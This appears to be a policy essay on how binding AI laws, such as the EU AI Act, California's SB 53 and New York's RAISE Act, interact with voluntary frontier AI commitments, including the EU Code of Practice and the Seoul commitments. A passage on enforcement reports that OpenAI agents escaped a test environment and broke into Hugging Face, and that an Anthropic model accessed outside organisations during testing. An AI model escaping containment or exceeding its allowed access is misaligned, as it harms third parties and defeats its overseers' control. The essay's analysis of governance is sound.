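# How Binding AI Laws and Voluntary International Frontier AI Initiatives Interact

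## Binding laws and voluntary initiatives on frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop these models and offer them to users worldwide. Since 2023, some governments have passed laws, backed by penalties, on how developers must manage the risks of their models, publish information about them and report serious incidents. Many governments have also signed international declarations, or persuaded companies to sign them. These contain promises on much the same subjects but carry no penalty for breaking them. The same developer often has both legal duties and voluntary commitments. OpenAI, for example, has duties under the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law. It also made safety commitments at a summit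 in Seoul in 2024 and signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026.

Voluntary initiatives are older than binding laws and, until recently, were the larger group. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that grew out of the first AI safety summit in 2023. It found in February 2026 that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions, such as the EU, South Korea and California, had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Bengio, Clare and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how these requirements would affect developers' practices or the actual risks.

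### What makes a rule binding

A binding law is a rule that a public authority or court can enforce against those it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. A voluntary initiative is an international declaration, code or set of commitments that states or companies join by choice and that carries no legal penalty of its own.

The EU wrote the AI Act as a regulation, which gives it direct legal force. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that under the EU treaties a regulation takes effect without further legislation by the member states. People can rely on it directly in national courts, and it binds private companies on the EU market as well as governments. The Act also covers providers outside the Union if their systems have effects inside it, so a developer in San Francisco that has never endorsed a European policy document must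 still follow the Act if it wants European customers.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019. It is addressed to governments, and those that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a similar recommendation in 2021 with the support of 193 countries. It also offers ethical guidance to companies, but they have no legal duty to follow it. Golpayegani and colleagues argue that the lack of legal obligation has limited the practical effect of such documents.

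*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reviews a long debate among legal scholars over binding rules, called "hard law", and non-binding ones, called "soft law". Legal positivists, who define law as binding, tend to reject the term "soft law" altogether. Other scholars reply that binding rules often fail in practice, and that non-binding texts can change behaviour by spreading information and building common expectations. Governments also have practical reasons to prefer non-binding texts, which are quicker and cheaper to negotiate, intrude less on national sovereignty, and are easier for signatories to revise as they learn. Private bodies can use these texts directly, which matters a good deal for frontier AI because a company can sign a declaration alongside governments but cannot become a party to a treaty between states.

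Shaffer and Pollack prefer a sliding scale to a sharp line between hard and soft law. They take the scale from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who rate an agreement on obligation (whether it legally binds), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, can interpret and apply it). An agreement that is weak on any of these is soft to that extent. Shaffer and Pollack concede that a judge still has to treat a text as binding or not, but the scale is more useful for understanding what the negotiators chose.

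Abbott and Snidal devised their framework for international agreements, but it also helps to sort national AI statutes. The EU's AI Act rates high on all three of the framework's criteria, since it binds developers, sets out their duties at length and gives the European Commission power to enforce them. Japan's AI Act of 2025 is also a statute, but it operates more like a voluntary initiative. Businesses are mainly asked to cooperate with government policy, and they face no fine if they do not. The government can look into problems and give advice.

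Treaties bind only the states and organisations that consent to them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. A signatory takes on the treaty's full duties only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page still showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into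 force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three member states still have to ratify.

Even then, the convention will reach AI companies mainly through national or EU rules, because each party chooses how to deal with private actors. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's own principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine intends to take "other appropriate measures". The convention may therefore change little inside the EU for a developer that already complies with the AI Act.

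### The main instruments

The table lists the voluntary initiatives first, then the binding laws, ending with Japan's lighter statute. Bletchley, Seoul, Paris (2025) and New Delhi are one series of AI summits. The Hiroshima texts come from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The two declarations of autumn 2026 were made outside the summit series.

| Instrument | Date and status | Addressees | Subject | Sanction |
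|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima principles and code | 30 October 2023 | Organisations developing advanced AI; the principles also cover other AI actors | Eleven actions on testing, security, reporting and related matters | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | States and the EU | Shared understanding of frontier risks; cooperation | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Companies, 16 at the start | Publication of safety frameworks | None |
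| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | States and international organisations | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | States and international organisations; separate company pledges | Wider access to AI and its benefits | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026; open to further leaders | Companies, governments and UN members | Testing, incident reporting, a possible international institution | None |
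| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | States and companies | Evaluation, accountability, early warning | None |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Companies and public bodies that provide or use AI | Banned practices, high-risk uses, general-purpose models | For providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
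| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety frameworks, transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
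| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | AI businesses serving the Korean market | High-impact uses, safety of very large models, labelling | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| Council of Europe convention | Open since September 2024; not in force | States and the EU | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No fines; parties report to a joint conference |
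| Japan AI Act | Full effect since September 2025 | Government, with a duty on businesses to cooperate | Promotion of AI, national planning | None; government may investigate and advise |

Binding laws put very different amounts of pressure on companies because their sanctions vary widely. A Korean fine of 30 million won is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is not.

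The AI Act and the voluntary frameworks also differ in scope, even where their headings look alike. *EU AI Act unpacked #12* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, compares the Act with several of these frameworks. It found that the Act separates high-risk systems, general-purpose models, and general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable and carry extra safety duties. The Hiroshima code applies to "advanced AI systems", which the G7 explains only as the most advanced ones. Apart from its rules on general-purpose models, the Act concerns particular uses of AI more than particular models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and apps that produce fake sexual images of real people, as well as high-risk uses such as CV-sorting software. Freshfields concluded that the voluntary frameworks can be a helpful starting point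 for some duties under the Act but will often not be enough for compliance.

Both declarations of autumn 2026 come closer to legal language than the earlier ones did. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission ask companies for safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing". Testing would become mandatory only if a legislature required it or a company bound itself to it by contract.

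The Paris Call, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), goes further by committing its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. This commitment repeats or reinforces a legal duty in countries where a regulator has issued detailed standards, but signatories have nothing yet to comply with where no authority has acted. In separate passages, policy makers recognise a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, and developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control.

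### What the Bletchley and Hiroshima texts provide on law

The 2023 texts are worth reading closely, since later initiatives built on them and both had to deal with the prospect of legislation.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories are most concerned with "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from models that depart from human intent, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They want to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country is to develop policies in proportion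 to them.

Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, but no companies did. The declaration assigns frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluations, and encourages them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. It does not ask developers for specific commitments or commit governments to passing laws.

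The declaration's wording on legislation is permissive. It uses the phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice, once about how countries might classify risks and once when acknowledging that their approaches may differ. The signatories say that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance and regulation. They also "note the relevance" of common principles and codes of conduct, where appropriate. The EU, which was in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, could therefore sign without changing its legal plans, and so could the United Kingdom and the United States, which had no comparable statute in preparation. For the same reason, nobody can use the declaration to show that a government has legislated too much or too little.

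Two days before Bletchley, the G7 had been more direct about the place of law. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), its leaders welcomed two documents and called on developers to commit to the second. The first, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, sets out eleven principles for AI actors in general. The second, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, expands them into eleven actions for developers. Under the first action, for example, developers should test their systems at several points before and after release, with attention to risks that range from help with weapons to models that copy themselves. Later actions cover reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model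 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The G7 calls the code "voluntary guidance" and asks organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The drafters therefore expected firmer measures to follow and did not present the code as an argument against legislation, though "governance and regulatory approaches" could include measures short of a statute. They also allowed each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way, so a country acts within the code's terms whether it uses the code as material for a law or leaves it as guidance.

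It is much less clear what should happen to the code once laws arrive. It has no expiry date, and the G7 planned to review and update it as a "living document". Its last line calls on organisations to comply with applicable legal frameworks, which presumably gives the law priority in a conflict. But the text does not settle whether a company that obeys a statute has met the code, or whether regulators should take compliance with the code into account. The strength of the language also varies. Organisations "should" do most things, are "encouraged" to do others and in a few places "commit" to act, but the code states no consequences if they fail. The G7 promised to work on monitoring tools with the OECD, and this later produced a public reporting framework.

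### How binding and non-binding rules affect each other

Shaffer and Pollack say that binding and voluntary rules can be complements, alternatives or antagonists, meaning that one can support, replace or undermine the other. They caution that these effects come from governments, companies and campaigners using one rule to strengthen or weaken another, not from the legal texts themselves. Different groups may use the same document for different purposes.

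Binding and non-binding rules complement each other in two main ways. A non-binding text can prepare for a binding one, as the G7 expected the Hiroshima code to do, or it can fill in the details of an existing law. The EU's AI Pact is a related case. The European Commission invites companies to pledge early compliance with key duties of the AI Act, which Freshfields describes as a voluntary commitment to start before the legal deadlines. The pledge makes sense only because the law is coming, and it may help the law work better by giving companies practice in complying.

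Binding laws and voluntary initiatives can be alternative ways to address the same problem. Governments tend to choose binding law where one party's cheating would seriously harm the others, and non-binding texts where facts are uncertain, many parties are involved or domestic ratification would be difficult. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven major AI developers, including commitments to test models for security risks and publicly report their capabilities. Congress had passed no law requiring these measures. Such an arrangement can be a sensible second best, but it can also last longer than anyone intended.

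Shaffer and Pollack argue that earlier scholars had largely overlooked the third relation, in which states or companies that dislike an existing rule may promote a new one to weaken it. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food, in which each side used different international bodies and rules to counter the other. They expect this to happen where powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs and where several international regimes overlap. It can also lead to harder bargaining over nonbinding texts, because more depends on the outcome, and make binding rules less certain as rival principles develop.

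Frontier AI has some of the same features, since the instruments overlap heavily and American developers bear much of the cost of complying with the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. But the clearest attempt to use a softer rule against a harder one came from inside the EU. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties, in place of the binding duties that the European Parliament wanted for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. The AI Act was still a draft, so the three governments were trying to prevent a binding rule, not weaken one already in force. They failed to prevent it, and the final Act contains enforceable duties for general-purpose models, but the negotiators kept a code and gave it a place in the law.

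## How the EU AI Act gives a voluntary code legal effect

Those negotiations produced the EU Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that provide general-purpose models can sign it to show how they meet the AI Act. The Code carries no penalties of its own, but it has legal effect because the Act places duties on every provider, lets providers rely on a code of practice as evidence that they meet those duties, and lets the Commission fine providers that do not.

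### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers must document certain information about their models and give it to authorities or to businesses that build on the models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content.

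Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* by the certification firm Nemko Digital. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

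The duties are broad. Article 55 requires a provider to reduce systemic risks, for instance, but does not specify how many tests to run or what level of risk is too high. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes this as deliberate, because detailed rules could have become obsolete before they took effect. The EU would normally leave the details to European standards bodies, but their work can take years and the duties were due to apply from August 2025. The Code was a quicker way to supply the details. The brief gives a partly inside view, because Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office and wrote it with Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface.

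### From Article 56 to a finished code

Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice at EU level, "taking into account international approaches". A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training content should be, which systemic risks exist, and how providers should assess and manage them. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw up the code, and civil society, industry and academics may support the work. Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done.

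Article 56 also allowed the Commission to issue common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. It would do this through implementing acts, which are binding measures that it adopts under a procedure involving the member states. Companies that disliked the draft Code therefore could not count on avoiding detailed rules by blocking it.

The AI Office ran the drafting process for eleven months. Thirteen independent experts led the writing, and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive versions. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July.

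The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are relevant to all providers. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only systemic-risk models, which the drafters expected to come from 5 to 15 companies at any time.

In the last step, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assessed the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the Commission had confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool. The duties began to apply the next day.

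The legislature has since changed this step. The original article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. This could have given the Code force beyond the companies that signed it. The Code did not need this power to work, and a July 2026 regulation amending the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. A favourable assessment makes a code usable as evidence but does not make it law.

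### What a signature changes

Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories that adhere to the Code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories can also join a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

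A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that it must "demonstrate compliance through other means". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that the provider could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. It should also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. For signatories, the Commission intends to focus on whether they are following the Code.

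Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of a company's commitments under a code of practice when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission has also accepted that signatories may need time to put every measure in place, including the cybersecurity measures in the safety chapter.

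But signing the Code does not protect a company from enforcement. The AI Office can still question signatories, and the Commission can fine them. Because the Code has no sanctions, the Commission can fine a signatory that breaks a commitment only if it establishes that the conduct infringed the Act. Prović notes that a company can follow the Code's copyright chapter and satisfy the AI Act's copyright provisions without necessarily complying with EU copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

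A provider that follows the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still judge whether that evidence is sufficient. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger effect. If a provider complies with one, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the first draft, points out that only harmonised standards can provide this "presumption of conformity".

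The practical difference between following the Code and following a harmonised standard may be small for now. The Commission has already found the Code adequate, so it would struggle to argue that a company broke the law by following it faithfully. The difference would matter more if a company followed the letter of a measure but the Commission thought the result was still unsafe, because a harmonised standard would put the company in a stronger position.

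### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories and one partial signatory. The full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe, and Cohere from Canada. Many of the others are small companies that are unlikely to have a systemic-risk model.

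Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In July 2025 it said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. A signature is not a reliable sign that a company agrees with the Code. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced that the company would sign but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

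The official assessment does not settle Kaplan's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act. The Commission and the Board assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act, so a code that covered all of them and added more would still pass. If Kaplan is right, a company could do less than the Code sets out and still comply with the law, as long as it could persuade the Commission.

The large Chinese developers have not signed the code either. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and none of them was on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026.

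### What the drafters took from international work

The phrase "taking into account international approaches" imposes a fairly weak duty. The AI Office must consider what other countries and international bodies are doing, but Article 56 does not name any particular text or require the Code to match one. It also does not let a company prove compliance by citing its promises under the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments. A company could submit the documents it wrote for those initiatives as part of its evidence, but the Commission would judge them against the Act.

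Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the drafters' statement that international approaches informed their work, along with industry practice and research on AI governance. CSIS goes further and describes the AI Act itself as inspired by the Hiroshima code.

Prović argues that the Code builds directly on a broad international consensus, except in its copyright measures, which reflect existing EU law. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts, the UK's guidance and the US risk management framework all call for similar practices, such as evaluating models and allowing some outside scrutiny. On this view, the EU was mainly giving legal weight to existing norms rather than exporting new ones.

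It is difficult to say how much of the Code came from the international texts. OpenAI and Anthropic already had internal policies on dangerous capabilities, and Prović notes that the Code's central document, the safety framework, mirrors them. The drafters could have taken the idea from the Seoul commitments, the companies or both. The international texts at least made it easier to present the practice as one that governments and developers already accepted.

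The Code goes beyond the voluntary initiatives mainly in its detail. It sets timelines and templates where the earlier texts stated aims, and it requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model when they release it or shortly afterwards. Signatories must also make particular people responsible for overseeing risk, give their safety teams enough resources and promote a healthy attitude to risk among staff.

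Earlier versions of the code included provisions to protect whistleblowers, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive. Prović thinks this would probably not protect employees outside the EU, where most of the staff who build frontier models for American companies work.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the delay as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. This period ended on 2 August 2026.

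The AI Office can begin by requesting documents or information, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before doing so. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn the provider of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order the provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

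A voluntary promise can also gain legal force under Article 93. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers during a structured dialogue to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. The promise would then bind the company directly, whereas a commitment under the Code serves only as evidence.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act's duties, failing to answer a formal request, denying access to a model or ignoring an order to act.

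The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That figure does not cover the whole AI Office, which has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so some evidence may come from outside.

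The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but specifies no amount. It also expands the office's duties by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described their contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing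 a model. The AI Office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said some providers had received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can issue another and then impose a fine.

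Attention soon turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described it as new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

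In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

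Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

A formal case would have to address the Act's research exemption. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which calls for risk assessments at set points throughout a model's development. The Code may help the Commission show what careful risk assessment looks like, but it cannot extend the Act to activities the legislature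 left out.

In the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk reports, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop ways to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. This weakness affects both signatories and non-signatories of the Code. The Code standardizes companies' reports so they are easier to compare, but this does not make false answers easier to detect unless someone has the access and staff to check them.

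### Is the Code voluntary in name only?

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission in 2025 of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The criticism has some merit, because a company that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU cannot opt out of the Act's duties, and the Commission has made signing the easier way to meet them. Prović acknowledges that other ways of complying may attract more scrutiny, and expects the Code to be the practical choice for most providers.

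The first information requests are further evidence of this. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Under the Act, the alternative to signing is to comply with Articles 53 and 55 another way, not with the Code's chapters. If Mätzler's wording reflects the AI Office's view, the Code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it, and refusing to sign changes their paperwork more than what they have to do.

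Supporters of the Code can reply that the alternatives are real because companies have used them. Meta has not signed the Code and xAI has signed only one of its three chapters, and neither has lost access to the EU market as a result. The legislature has also removed the power to give the Code general validity, which would have been the most direct way to impose it. Some of the pressure critics object to comes from the Act itself, because without a code providers would have the same duties and exposure to fines but would know less about how the Commission would interpret those duties.

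The reply is legally convincing because no company has a duty to sign. It is less convincing about content, because nobody outside the Commission knows how far a company can depart from the Code and still comply with the Act. Enforcement is only four months old, and its public steps have been requests for information. A decision on Meta would be especially informative because Meta claims that the Code exceeds the Act. If the Commission accepted less from Meta than the Code requires, signatories would have good reason to ask why they should keep doing more.

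## How the Seoul safety commitments entered legislation

The EU Code's safety chapter centers on the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model approaches that level. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, over a year before the Code appeared, sixteen companies promised to publish such documents. California and New York have since written the safety framework into law, and South Korea has legally required developers of very large models to manage the risks of those models. These rules differ from the original promise, especially on whether a developer must hold back a dangerous model.

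### The promise made in Seoul

The UK and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the names. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

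The text has eight numbered commitments under three headings: managing risk, accountability within the company, and transparency to outsiders. To show how it had met them, each company was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Under the second commitment, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It chooses them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and in line with any relevant international agreements that government has joined. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

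Under the fourth commitment, if a model reaches a threshold, the company may develop or deploy the model further only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This is a strong promise, but the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may also change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publicly explains why. It can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies, but it should still share the details with trusted actors.

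According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations at the same summit also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Legislators could then have adopted official thresholds, which would have been more demanding than each company's own, but none of the laws that followed contains one.

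### The clauses compared

The table compares the Seoul promise with the later rules. The Korean column is based on Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article on the statute, its decree and the official guidelines.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Developer, with input from its home government as appropriate | Developer, normally using measurable tiers of capability | Developer | Developer | No threshold for unacceptable risk; developer rates its own risks |
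| Duty to stop | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Yes, until the developer finds the risks acceptable | Only if the developer's own framework contains one | Only if the developer's own framework contains one | None stated |
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework and information on how it applies it | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework, with limited redactions, and a report on each new model | Framework, with limited redactions, and a report on each new model | Nothing specific to frontier risk plans, which go to the ministry |
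| Who reviews | No designated reviewer | AI Office, which receives the full framework | No agency approves the framework; the Attorney General can sue | No agency approves the framework; a state office oversees the law and the Attorney General can sue | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Penalty | None | None under the Code; under the AI Act, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 30 million won, after a one-year grace period |

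### The EU Code keeps the duty to stop

Prović calls the EU Code the world's first major effort to turn high-level AI safety principles into enforceable measures. Of the later texts, the Code is closest to the Seoul promise. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Otherwise they must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, add safeguards, and then reassess the risks.

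The developer still decides what risk is acceptable, but the Code limits how it can do so. For the main systemic risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so that the framework covers future dangers. The developer must also estimate when the model will reach the next tier. When it compares a model with its criteria, it must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of the model's abilities or safeguards that users get around.

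The Seoul commitments had no comparable rules on how to draw a threshold, and no designated regulator to check the result. Under the Code, signatories must send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of its final approval. They must also send a report on each model that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. Because the Code serves as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, an inadequate justification can contribute to a case that ends in a fine.

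The public may learn less under the Code than under the Seoul commitments, because signatories of the Code publish only a summary of their framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Home governments also have a smaller role under the Code. Signatories describe whether and how governments influence their decisions to proceed, but they do not commit to seeking government input on the thresholds.

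### California and New York enforce the developer's own rules

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

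The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition specifies which harms developers should plan for, but developers decide how close a model may come to causing them.

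SB 53 has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. The nearest provision requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". A company could carry out that review, find a serious risk and still release the model if its framework allowed it.

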